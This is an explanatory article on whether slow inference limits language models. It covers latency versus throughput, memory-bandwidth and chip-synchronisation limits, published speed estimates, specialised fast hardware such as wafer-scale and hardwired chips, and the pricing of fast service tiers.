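# Is slow inference a serious problem for the capability of language models?

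## What does it mean to say that a language model is slow?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, normally producing its output in small pieces, one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Inference means running a trained model to get output. A short chat answer takes a few seconds. A hard mathematical question or a programming job can take minutes or hours, partly because the model first writes thousands of words of intermediate reasoning. People disagree about whether this delay limits what language models can do or only annoys users. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "slow" can refer to several different quantities.

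### How a model produces text

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and on average about three quarters of an English word. The model represents each token as a number that identifies an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The network is a stack of layers. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres in orbit, describes a typical layer as an attention block, which relates the tokens to one another, followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. Running the input through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and it normally produces one new token.

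Inference has two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel, because they are all available at the start. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time. The pass that produces the hundredth token takes the ninety-ninth as part of its input, so it cannot start until the ninety-ninth exists. The model stores results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, but each new token still requires a pass through every layer, and ordinary chips spend most of that pass fetching data from memory.

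Chains of thought and agents have made the decoding phase much longer. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token in the chain becomes input to the next pass, so a longer chain gives the model more sequential computation before it answers. An agent is a program that lets a model act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's programming agent works. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model either answers or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and runs the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

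### Latency, throughput and serial speed

Latency is the time that one request, or one operation, takes from start to finish. Engineers usually measure it in two parts. The time to first token runs from when a user submits a request to the first token of output, and includes queuing, network delays and prefill. The time per output token is the average interval between tokens after that. It determines the serial speed, which is the number of tokens per second generated for a single user or chain of reasoning. In an example from Troch and colleagues, a time per output token of 10 milliseconds means 100 tokens per second for one user.

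Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a system produces for all its users together. It can be high even when each user's response is slow, because providers process many requests in the same forward pass, as a batch. If a batch holds 64 requests and a pass takes 20 milliseconds, the system produces 3,200 tokens per second, but each user gets only 50. Adding a second identical machine doubles the throughput to 6,400 tokens per second, and each user still gets 50. The chip maker Cerebras (2026) likewise says that adding graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most models run, raises throughput without necessarily speeding up any one response. Cerebras has an interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to GPUs, but the arithmetic of batches supports it.

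Raising throughput can also worsen latency. Larger batches use the hardware better and lower the cost per token, but past a certain size they make each pass take longer. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, therefore describes batching as a trade of latency for throughput. A provider may serve ten times as many tokens per second in total as before without giving a user one long answer any sooner.

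### The time equation

For a single task, the parts add up as follows:

wall-clock time = time to first token + (number of dependent steps × time per step) + time spent waiting for tools, tests and people

Wall-clock time is the real time that elapses. Dependent steps each need the result of the step before, so they cannot run at the same time. In ordinary decoding, each token is a dependent step, so the time per step is the time per output token.

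If an answer needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning, then at 50 tokens per second each step takes 20 milliseconds and the reasoning takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. At 750 tokens per second, each step takes about 1.3 milliseconds and the same reasoning takes 27 seconds. Both speeds are realistic. The OpenAI engineers Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that the company's earlier flagship models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, ran at roughly 65 tokens per second, and 750 is the top speed of a service that OpenAI began to preview in August 2026.

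For an agent, the first and last terms of the equation recur in every round. Troch and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the model runs on a satellite in low orbit and its users reach it through a geostationary relay. Each exchange with the ground would add about 520 milliseconds. Someone in a chat would hardly mind, but an agent whose tools stay on Earth may incur the delay again at each dependent tool call. 200 such calls would add 104 seconds, almost four times as long as the fast model in the example needs for all its reasoning. Troch and colleagues say that the number of exchanges that have to happen in sequence is what matters.

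The middle term is complicated because the number of tokens a model writes can differ from the number of dependent steps a problem requires. A model may repeat itself, check a result three times or explore a branch that leads nowhere, and each of those tokens takes a pass that the problem did not require. A token count therefore measures how many steps the model took, but not the minimum that would have been enough.

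### When is a model fast enough?

The first chatbots were considered slow if they generated text more slowly than a person could read it. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025 alongside a technical paper of the same name, puts that benchmark at 10 tokens per second, which is faster than people usually read. An undated essay, *Why we need more compute for inference*, converts a reading speed of 250 words per minute to about 6 tokens per second. As long as people read every token as it appeared, they gained little from a model that generated text faster than they could read.

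Epoch AI calls this benchmark obsolete because models now reason at length about complex problems and work inside agents. Such a model writes most of its text for its own use, and people don't read that text as fast as the model produces it, if they read it at all. At 10 tokens per second, the 20,000-token answer would take 33 minutes, and the user would have nothing to read for nearly all of that time.

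No single figure has replaced the old one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a later estimate of the world's inference capacity, assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. In *Speed vs intelligence*, the software developer Alderson finds that output below 50 tokens per second feels increasingly slow and that 100 to 200 feels fast, but he concedes that visible output is a shrinking share of what a model produces. Epoch AI's figure is an assumption and Alderson's are personal impressions, and both still describe somebody watching a screen. The sensible measure for unseen reasoning is the task's deadline, which varies by orders of magnitude from one task to another.

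### Two views of the delay

On one view, slowness is an engineering problem. The time per step depends on chips, the links between them and software, all of which can improve a great deal. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern considers it plausible that large programs that took a model seconds to write in 2025 could one day take milliseconds.

The other view is that some problems are inherently slow to solve because their steps depend on one another, and parallel hardware cannot take the tenth step before the ninth. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that this is true of many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and the simulation of physical systems. They grant that their claim is about the general case, and that many practical instances may allow a shortcut or a good approximation.

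In the time equation, the engineering view is about the time per step and the intrinsic view is about the number of steps. The time per step can fall a long way while the number of steps stays the same, so both views can be true, and their advocates partly recognise this. Liu and colleagues call for processors with lower latency, which would make little sense if they thought the time per step was fixed. The two sides disagree about how far the number of steps can shrink. Several of Gwern's proposals for faster inference reduce the number of steps, for example by pruning the chain of thought or by training the model to do the same work in a few passes. If that works on hard problems without loss of accuracy, the intrinsic view loses much of its practical importance, but if accuracy falls as the chains get shorter, the view gains support.

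People sometimes confuse the intrinsic view with a more pessimistic one. In *Inference Blindness*, the blogger mtrajan calls decoding "irreducibly slow" and treats the time needed to move data as a physical constraint that engineers can only work around. Taken literally, this claim about the time per step does not fit the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the 750-token service runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard version of the same model.

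### What each view predicts

The four invented tasks below give numerical examples of the predictions for whole tasks. The times leave out the time to first token.

| Task | At 50 tokens/s | At 750 tokens/s | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 500 tokens | 10 s | 0.7 s | 15× |
| Long reasoning, 20,000 tokens | 400 s | 27 s | 15× |
| 20,000 tokens plus 300 s of software tests | 700 s | 327 s | 2.1× |
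| Harder problem, 200,000 dependent tokens | 4,000 s | 267 s | 15× |

On the engineering view, tasks that consist mostly of generation should speed up in proportion to hardware speed. Tasks with a lot of waiting should speed up at first and then stop getting faster, because the tests take 300 seconds however fast the model is. Yu and Nathan saw this start to happen. Generation had once been the slowest part of their agent's work, so nobody noticed the overhead of the servers that validate and route each request. When OpenAI prepared a coding model with a target of 1,000 tokens per second, that overhead became too large to ignore, and the engineers had to redesign the connection between agent and model before users could notice the extra speed. Yu and Nathan report that the redesign made whole agent runs about 40 per cent faster.

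The intrinsic view is consistent with the last column of the table, where faster steps speed up a long chain by the same factor as a short one. It predicts that hard problems will stay slow relative to easy ones on any machine, and that buying more chips of the same speed will not speed up a chain whose steps all depend on each other. It also implies that longer chains will use up part of each gain in speed as people turn to harder problems. In the table, the problem with ten times as many steps still takes 267 seconds on the fast service, two thirds of the time the easier one took on the slow service.

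### Three meanings of "serious"

Slowness can be serious in the weak sense that it is inconvenient, because someone has to wait longer for the same result. Researchers at OpenAI, for instance, commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company expects faster generation to allow several such rounds in a working day. That would make the work meaningfully faster, although the slower model could run each experiment too.

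Slow inference can also be a serious problem because avoiding it costs money. Small batches use the hardware less efficiently, so faster output is more expensive to produce. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) analyse a market in which a seller offers a fast, expensive tier to impatient buyers and a slow, cheap one to the rest. In their model, the value of a task to a buyer is proportional to (L_max − L)^γ, where L is the latency, L_max is the longest delay the buyer can tolerate, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the buyer cares about time. If an answer takes half the tolerable delay, a patient buyer with γ = 0.1 still gets 93 per cent of the value of an instant answer, while an impatient one with γ = 0.6 gets 66 per cent. McDougall and Sankaralingam assume this formula rather than derive it from customers' behaviour. They also class the output of reasoning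 models as largely insensitive to latency, whereas Epoch AI cites the same models as a reason why speed matters more than ever. Which view is right for a given job depends on whether a person, or another step of the work, is waiting for the result.

At L = L_max the value is zero for both buyers, and slowness is serious in the strong sense that the task cannot be done at all. The software company Intercom ran into such a limit with Fin, its customer-service agent, whose replies began after a median of 7 seconds. Intercom wanted to add a small reasoning model that would write about 2,000 tokens of thought on difficult questions. At the original 11.35 milliseconds per token, this would have taken nearly 23 seconds, which Intercom judged too slow to use, however good the reasoning. Its engineers then cut the time per token to 3.1 milliseconds, so the same 2,000 tokens took about 6 seconds. At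 that speed, a question that needed 20,000 tokens would still have taken 62 seconds.

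## Why does each token take as long as it does?

A chip spends most of each decoding step fetching data, so the time per token depends mainly on how much data it fetches and, when several chips share a model, on how long they wait for one another.

### Reading the weights

A trained model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, because the processor's own memory is far too small to hold them. To produce one token for one user, the processor fetches each weight it needs and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. It then fetches the same weights again for the next token. Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that this leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

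Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory, thus sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. Generating a token requires reading all of them, and NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, reads at most 3.3 TB per second. Each token therefore takes at least 42 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 24 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token is 140 billion operations. The H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ per second, so its arithmetic units are busy for only 0.14 milliseconds, or about a third of one per cent of the time.

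Storing each weight in 4 bits, at some risk to accuracy, cuts the 140 GB to 35 GB and the time per token to 10.6 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 94 tokens per second. Spreading the 16-bit weights over eight chips instead means that each chip reads 17.5 GB at the same time as the others, which takes 5.3 milliseconds and allows 189 tokens per second. Doing both takes 1.3 milliseconds and allows about 750 tokens per second. These speeds are upper limits, because they assume that every chip reaches its advertised bandwidth and that chips exchange results instantly.

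Many recent models avoid reading most of their weights for each token. In a mixture of experts, each feed-forward block is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Qwen3.5-397B-17B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token. At 8 bits per weight and the H100's bandwidth, reading those 17 billion takes 5 milliseconds, compared with 120 for the whole model. The saving shrinks when several users share a pass, because their tokens use different experts. If each token goes to one expert in 16 at random, a pass with b tokens reads on average a fraction 1 − (15/16)^b of the experts. That is 6 per cent for one token, 64 per cent for 16 tokens and 98 per cent for 64.

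A long context, by contrast, makes each token take longer, because at every step the chip also reads the stored results for earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. Reading the larger cache would raise the minimum time per token from 42 milliseconds to 55 and lower the maximum speed from 24 tokens per second to 18. With 4-bit weights, the cache at 128,000 tokens would be larger than the model.

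### Why providers batch requests

Since the chip has to fetch every weight anyway, it can apply each one to many users' tokens before fetching the next. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long at a batch of about 300 requests. Beyond that, larger batches no longer reduce the chip time per token.

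Each user has a separate key-value cache, so a batch of requests can't share the reading of the cache as it shares the reading of the weights. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the minimum step time at small batch sizes as (batch size × cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth. Its example is a model with 13 billion weights on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with a context of 8,192 tokens and a hypothetical compact cache. The last column below is calculated from the step time.

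| Batch size | Time per step | Tokens/s, all users | Tokens/s, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 1,429 | 179 |
| 64 | 17.0 ms | 3,757 | 59 |
| 240 | 53.0 ms | 4,529 | 19 |

Going from one user to eight cuts each user's speed by a quarter and raises total output sixfold. Going from 64 to 240 cuts each user's speed by two thirds, raises total output by about a fifth, and would need more memory than the eight chips have. Real systems behave similarly. *SiFAR* reports that on eight H200s, a later version of the H100 with more memory, the time per token rose more than 3.5-fold as the batch size went from 1 to 256, while total output grew up to 70-fold.

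*Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen et al., 2026) argues that providers should stop enforcing latency limits for agents, since nobody watches their tokens appear. In its tests, an eight-GPU server handling a stream of agent sessions with 64,000-token contexts produced 5,130 tokens per second in total with no latency limits, 4,260 with a typical limit on the time to first token, and 2,050 with the tightest setting. Total output is the right measure for an operator with hundreds of sessions to finish, but joining a larger batch still slows down a single agent with a deadline.

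### Steinhardt's estimate

A provider who cares more about speed than cost can split the work across more chips. Steinhardt (2022) examined how fast this could make inference in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, because the speed of future AI systems would affect how quickly they could do research.

Steinhardt's analysis treats a forward pass as a chain of matrix multiplications. Each multiplication must finish before the next can start, but several chips can share a single multiplication, with each handling one square block of the weight matrix. In his example, multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a batch of 256 takes 25 microseconds on one A100, the GPU that preceded the H100, and about 6 microseconds on four A100s in a two-by-two grid.

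Suppose each block measures m by m and the batch holds b requests. Each chip then performs 2m²b operations, reads or writes 2m² + 4mb bytes in its memory, and sends or receives 4mb bytes over the network. If the provider divides both m and b by k, the arithmetic per chip falls by a factor of k³ but the bytes fall only by k². Moving the bytes now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the time falls by k². The chip does 1/k³ of the work in 1/k² of the time, so its utilisation (the share of its arithmetic capacity in use) drops to 1/k. Halving utilisation makes the pass four times faster but doubles the cost of each token, and cutting utilisation to a tenth would make the pass a hundred times faster.

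For a model like Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model from 2022, Steinhardt counts 160 multiplications in sequence. The ideal formula gives around 1 microsecond for each on A100s. He raises this to 4 or 5 microseconds to allow for imperfect utilisation and some latency, which gives about 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second. Running at that speed would require between 512 and 2,048 GPUs.

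The formula divides bytes by bandwidth, so it leaves out the fixed delay before any data arrives, which occurs even for a single byte. Steinhardt estimates this delay at 1 to 2 microseconds per multiplication, counting both memory and network. He includes it in the estimate of 0.7 milliseconds but not in the k² rule, and he warns that it would eventually become the bottleneck. Its effect shows up quickly. If 1.5 of each multiplication's 4.5 microseconds are fixed, halving the utilisation cuts the other 3 to 0.75, so the multiplication becomes twice as fast instead of four times as fast. With that fixed delay, 160 multiplications take at least 0.24 milliseconds, however many chips the provider adds.

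### The cost of synchronisation

In a 2025 technical paper for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil asked why nobody served models much faster if Steinhardt's trade held without limit. His model divides a forward pass into arithmetic, memory reads and writes, network transfer, and fixed latency. Fixed latency turned out to be a much larger obstacle than Steinhardt had assumed.

When several chips share a multiplication, each computes only part of the result. They have to add up the parts and distribute the sum before the next multiplication can start. This operation, called an all-reduce, is the usual way chips synchronise. Epoch AI puts its base latency at 30 microseconds on a DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, even when the chips exchange only one byte. The simplest way of splitting a model requires two synchronisations per layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 per token, which take 4.8 milliseconds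 in total, seven times Steinhardt's estimate for the entire pass.

The 30 microseconds, however, are specific to one protocol in NVIDIA's communication library. Erdil's detailed model uses a faster protocol with a base latency of 6.8 microseconds. On eight H200s in 2026, *SiFAR* measured 5.1 microseconds for a small message, including 3.2 for barriers, where the chips confirm that they are all ready. At 5.1 microseconds each, 160 synchronisations take 0.8 milliseconds. Software can evidently remove much of the delay, but 0.8 milliseconds is still more than Steinhardt allowed for everything.

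Synchronisation delays limit how much extra chips can speed up inference. When *SiFAR* spread Llama 3.1 8B over eight GPUs instead of one, the time per token fell from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds. A perfect eightfold speedup would have cut it to 0.34. Synchronisation took 30 per cent of the 1.43 milliseconds, and delays inside each chip and poor use of memory bandwidth help to explain the rest. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, find that communication can take 30 to 40 per cent of decoding time. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, conclude that high memory bandwidth is useful only if each synchronisation takes around 1 microsecond.

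Part of the reason is historical. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), inference in data centres usually ran on one chip before language models. Only training needed many linked chips, and the designers of those links prioritised bandwidth much more than low latency.

When a model runs on a few chips, or with a very long context, reading data from memory takes most of the time. Once a provider has added enough chips to make the reading fast, synchronising the chips becomes the main delay. Patel and Singh's claim that memory is the decisive constraint is therefore compatible with Erdil's view that latency between chips matters more for inference at scale.

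### How speed depends on model size and bandwidth

A simplified version of Erdil's model yields two rules of thumb. It assumes short contexts, unlimited network bandwidth and a dense language model, which uses all its weights for every token. If one chip would take time m to read all the weights, n chips together take m/n.

Synchronisation takes longer as n grows. If the chips form a square grid, each synchronisation involves a row or column of about √n chips. Passing partial sums around a ring of that size and returning the total takes 2(√n − 1) hops. Let a be the number of layers, times the synchronisations per layer, times the duration of a hop. The time per token is then:

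T = 2a(√n − 1) + m/n

For the 70-billion-weight model, m is 42.4 milliseconds. Erdil assumes four synchronisations per layer, because a grid of chips needs more of them than the simplest split, and 1 microsecond per hop. With 80 layers, a is 0.32 milliseconds. The formula gives these times, if one ignores that a single H100 could not hold the model:

| Chips | Reading weights | Synchronisation | Total | Tokens/s |
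|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

There is a best number of chips even for a buyer to whom money is no object, and a hundred chips are hardly faster than eight. To find the best number, set the derivative of T with respect to n to zero. This gives a/√n = m/n², so n = (m/a)^(2/3). Putting that value back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

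T = 3 · a^(2/3) · m^(1/3) − 2a

For large models the last term is small, and the rules follow from the first term. Since m is the size of the weights divided by memory bandwidth, T is inversely proportional to the cube root of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore cuts the time per token by about 21 per cent and raises speed by 26 per cent, and it takes eight times the bandwidth to double the speed. Erdil tests the rule on Groq's chips, which keep weights in memory on the processor itself and read up to 80 TB per second, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, so by this rule Groq's chips should be about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest provider on NVIDIA chips.

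The time per token grows with the square root of model size, because size affects the formula in two ways. First, m grows in proportion to the number of weights, N, which contributes a factor of N^(1/3). Second, larger models have more layers, roughly in proportion to N^(1/4), and a grows with the number of layers, which contributes (N^(1/4))^(2/3) = N^(1/6). The product of these factors is N^(1/2). If a model with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens per second, one with 70 billion should run at 135 and one with 405 billion at 56. Erdil found these figures consistent with the speeds of leading providers on NVIDIA hardware. Google's measurements of its PaLM models on its own chips also fit. The 8-billion-weight model took 4 milliseconds per token, which implies 11 milliseconds at 62 billion weights and 33 at 540 billion. The measured times were 13 and 32.

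Erdil cautions against relying too heavily on this agreement, since the simple model leaves out several effects that appear to cancel out. The formula also overestimates absolute speeds because it ignores the base latency of each synchronisation. In his detailed model, Llama 3 70B reaches at most 152 tokens per second on H100s, even with 8-bit weights, compared with 105 on V100s, which are two generations older. These limits apply to ordinary decoding on NVIDIA chips of that period, and commercial services have since advertised much higher speeds. Methods that produce several tokens per pass, such as speculative decoding, also change the calculation.

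### Time lost to software

Even the simple speed limit set by memory bandwidth is hard to reach in practice. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, by Spector, Juravsky and colleagues at Stanford, measures how close ordinary software comes to it when one H100 generates a single sequence with Llama 3.2 1B. The model's weights take up 2.48 GB, so at full bandwidth the chip could perform about 1,350 forward passes per second. Two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of that bandwidth.

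The cause was how software divides the work. A GPU runs a forward pass as a sequence of about a hundred small programs, called kernels, each carrying out a few operations. A kernel normally can't start until every part of the previous one has finished. Launching it takes another 1.3 to 2.1 microseconds, and then it has to wait for its first weights to arrive. The chip reads no weights during these gaps. With seven kernels in each of 16 layers and 5 microseconds lost per kernel, which Spector and colleagues consider optimistic, the gaps add 0.56 milliseconds to a pass that should take 0.74, which alone reduces the speed from 1,350 passes per second to about 770.

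Spector and colleagues replaced the sequence with a single program, a megakernel, which starts loading the weights for the next operation before the current one finishes. It used 78 per cent of the bandwidth and ran almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang on the same chip.

Gaps between operations take up an unusually large share of the time in a model this small, because each operation is so short. They also slow larger models when the work is split across so many chips that each chip's portion is small. On eight H200s, the megakernels in *SiFAR* generated tokens 1.3 times as fast as vLLM for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 times as fast for Qwen3.5-397B-17B.

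On the newer B200 chip, the Stanford megakernel took about 0.6 milliseconds per pass, whereas bandwidth alone would allow about 3,000 passes per second, or 0.33 milliseconds each. Only 0.03 milliseconds went on waiting for weights. The largest share, 0.25 milliseconds, went on storing intermediate results and loading them again for the next operation, which could not start without them.

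## How much faster can the same model be run, and at what price?

Hardware limits how fast a model can run, however good the software. In his talk *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam estimates this maximum speed using LIMINAL, a performance model he developed with colleagues at NVIDIA.

### LIMINAL's speed limits

LIMINAL calculates the time per token as follows:

time per token = the longer of (arithmetic time, memory time) + time spent waiting for other chips

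A chip can work on one set of weights while it fetches the next, so only the slower of the two counts toward the total time. Communication between chips adds to that time. The calculation assumes 8-bit weights, chips that reach their full bandwidth, and no delays from software.

For Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights, LIMINAL puts the maximum speed for a single user at 86 tokens per second on eight GPUs with HBM3, the H100's type of memory. The limit rises to 290 on 32 GPUs and 776 on 128. These figures are for a context of 4,000 tokens. With a context of 128,000, the limit on 128 GPUs falls only to 743.

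Mixture-of-experts models have higher speed limits because they read fewer weights per token. On 128 GPUs, Sankaralingam gives limits of 2,400 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3 and 5,000 for the smaller GPT-OSS-120B. These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. LIMINAL's first version gave DeepSeek V3 only 661 tokens per second, because its formula included reading every expert's weights for each token.

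The LIMINAL paper reports that its predictions had a mean error of 7.6 per cent compared with models running on real hardware. In an early check, though, an H100 took 736 microseconds for a multiplication that LIMINAL predicted would take 146. The paper attributes much of the gap to inefficient software, so a provider that does not tune its software carefully will probably get far lower speeds than LIMINAL predicts.

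### What synchronisation costs

A rough calculation reproduces the result for Llama 405B. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 405 GB. If 128 chips share it, each reads 3.2 GB per token, which takes 0.79 milliseconds at 4 TB per second. If each of the 126 layers also needs three exchanges between chips, of 1.5 microseconds each, the 378 exchanges add 0.57 milliseconds. The whole pass then takes 1.36 milliseconds, which allows about 740 tokens per second.

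The 1.5-microsecond delay is optimistic. *SiFAR* measured 5.1 microseconds on eight GPUs with its own software, and Epoch AI's figure for a standard protocol was 30 microseconds. The blogger Wayne measured 22.7 microseconds on four GPUs with NVIDIA's communication library. The table shows how fast Llama 405B would run on the 128 chips at each of these delays.

| Delay per exchange | All 378 exchanges | Time per token | Tokens/s |
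|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 µs | 0.57 ms | 1.36 ms | 736 |
| 5.1 µs | 1.93 ms | 2.72 ms | 368 |
| 22.7 µs | 8.58 ms | 9.37 ms | 107 |
| 30 µs | 11.34 ms | 12.13 ms | 82 |

With the slowest exchanges between chips, 128 GPUs are no faster than LIMINAL's limit for eight GPUs. The measured delays come from small groups of chips, so an exchange among 128 would probably take longer.

Network engineers plan for generation speeds below LIMINAL's limits. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a paper on the links between AI chips, assumes 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, or 40 to 100 tokens per second. It allows exchanges between chips to take at most a tenth of that time, with 4 to 10 microseconds for each exchange. These figures fit a model with 126 layers and two exchanges per layer. At 750 tokens per second, the same assumptions would leave about 0.5 microseconds per exchange.

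Faster memory alone soon stops helping. LIMINAL assumes that memory stacked directly on the processor would have eight times the bandwidth of HBM3. In the rough calculation, this cuts the reading time from 0.79 to 0.1 milliseconds. The exchanges still take 0.57 milliseconds, so the speed only doubles, to about 1,500 tokens per second. Infinitely fast memory would allow no more than 1,760 tokens per second.

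LIMINAL's results for future hardware range from 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with a context of 128,000 tokens. They cover stacked memory, chips that hold all their data on the processor, and chips the size of a silicon wafer. At 10,000 tokens per second, a model like Llama 405B would have 100 microseconds per token. Even if exchanges took up all of that time, each could last only 0.26 microseconds. The LIMINAL paper concludes that such speeds require new algorithms as well as better hardware. These algorithms would have to do more of the work in parallel, or need less memory and arithmetic, as smaller models and shorter contexts do.

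Some chip designers expect larger gains. *RPU* (2026) proposes a chip built for reasoning models, with much higher memory bandwidth than a GPU. In simulations with Llama 405B, it had up to 45 times lower latency than an H100 system using the same power.

### Ultrafast and wafer-scale chips

OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, which matches LIMINAL's limit for Llama 405B on 128 GPUs, although OpenAI has not published Sol's size. OpenAI says Ultrafast is up to 14 times as fast as its Standard service, which implies that Standard runs at roughly 54 tokens per second. That speedup applies only to generation. In Cerebras's own test on office tasks, whole jobs ran 5.6 times as fast.

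Ultrafast runs on chips made by Cerebras. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes a single chip from each wafer. *28th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) reports that this chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 900,000 processor cores. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that each wafer has 44 GB of on-chip memory, where the model's weights stay. The cores can read this memory much faster than a GPU can read the separate memory chips beside it. They also exchange results across the same piece of silicon, without cables or switches.

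If a model is too large for one wafer, Cerebras puts consecutive groups of layers on different wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. Data crosses between wafers only once per group of layers, whereas GPUs that split every layer between them have to synchronise several times per layer. Adding wafers makes room for a larger model but doesn't speed up output for any one user, because only one wafer works on a given token at a time while the others can process other users' tokens.

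The main limitation is memory capacity. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB in 16-bit form, so it needs at least four wafers. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need 23, with a total area of about 1,300 H100s, before storing any user's context. The key-value cache that Patel and Singh calculated for a single context of 128,000 tokens would fill almost a whole wafer.

Fast chips with little memory are therefore a poor choice for slow, cheap service. In LIMINAL's results for Llama 70B with a short context, wafer-scale chips and other designs that rely on on-chip memory are nearly ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives at low speeds per user. At very high speeds per user, the same results show a wafer-scale design producing at least ten times as many tokens per watt as a system with HBM3.

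The capacity limit may also affect which models a company trains. mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises* speculates that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 Sol to fit on Cerebras's chips, and that this could explain why some users found it less intelligent than Anthropic's Fable 5. The evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI reportedly finished the underlying training run in March 2026, two months after signing a large deal with Cerebras. If the guess is right, Standard customers also got a less intelligent model for the sake of Ultrafast's speed, since both services run the same model.

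### Other fast chips

NVIDIA has added on-chip memory to its range with the Groq 3 LPX, which is based on technology it licensed from the chip company Groq. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes a rack with 256 of these chips and 128 GB of on-chip memory in total, or half a gigabyte per chip. To serve larger models, NVIDIA combines it with a rack of ordinary GPUs, which have much more memory and share the work of decoding.

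NVIDIA (2026) reports that, in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the LPX ran Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens. If each pass produced one token and each weight took 8 bits, the system must have read the weights at about 105 TB per second, as fast as 32 H100s together. Gemma 4 31B is small, however. If Erdil's square-root rule held for this hardware, a dense model with 405 billion weights would run at about 940 tokens per second. NVIDIA also claims the LPX is four times as responsive as the nearest alternative but doesn't name the competitor, which makes the claim hard to check.

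Stacked memory, one of the technologies in LIMINAL's forecasts, is also being brought to market. In August 2026, the chip company d-Matrix presented Raptor, which has memory stacked under the processor. According to HotHardware, d-Matrix claims that Raptor can serve 32 users at once at 785 tokens per second each with Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, and at 2,121 each with GLM 5.2, another open-weight model. HotHardware presumes that these figures are for a whole rack and notes that d-Matrix has revealed little else about Raptor's performance. If independent tests confirm the figures, stacked memory will have reached roughly the speeds LIMINAL predicts while serving many users at once.

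The start-up Taalas avoids reading weights from memory by building them into the chip's circuits. Taalas says its HC1 chip, which has Llama 3.1 8B built in, generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator. Its main drawback is that it can run only this model, as CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) points out. Users can adjust the context length and add small sets of extra weights, but a new model requires a new chip.

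Taalas has also simulated a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, spread over many such chips. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second per user. This is more than LIMINAL's developers think possible without new algorithms, but their analysis covers chips that load weights from memory. At that speed, each token would take about 83 microseconds, which leaves less than 1.4 microseconds for each of the model's 61 layers, including any exchanges between chips. The simulation doesn't show whether a real system could run this fast.

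### The price of speed

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 with up to 2.5 times the speed at six times the price. Under Steinhardt's ideal k² rule, the cost of a token grows with the square root of speed, so 2.5 times the speed should cost 1.6 times as much. The actual price increase was closer to the square of the speed-up, which is 6.25.

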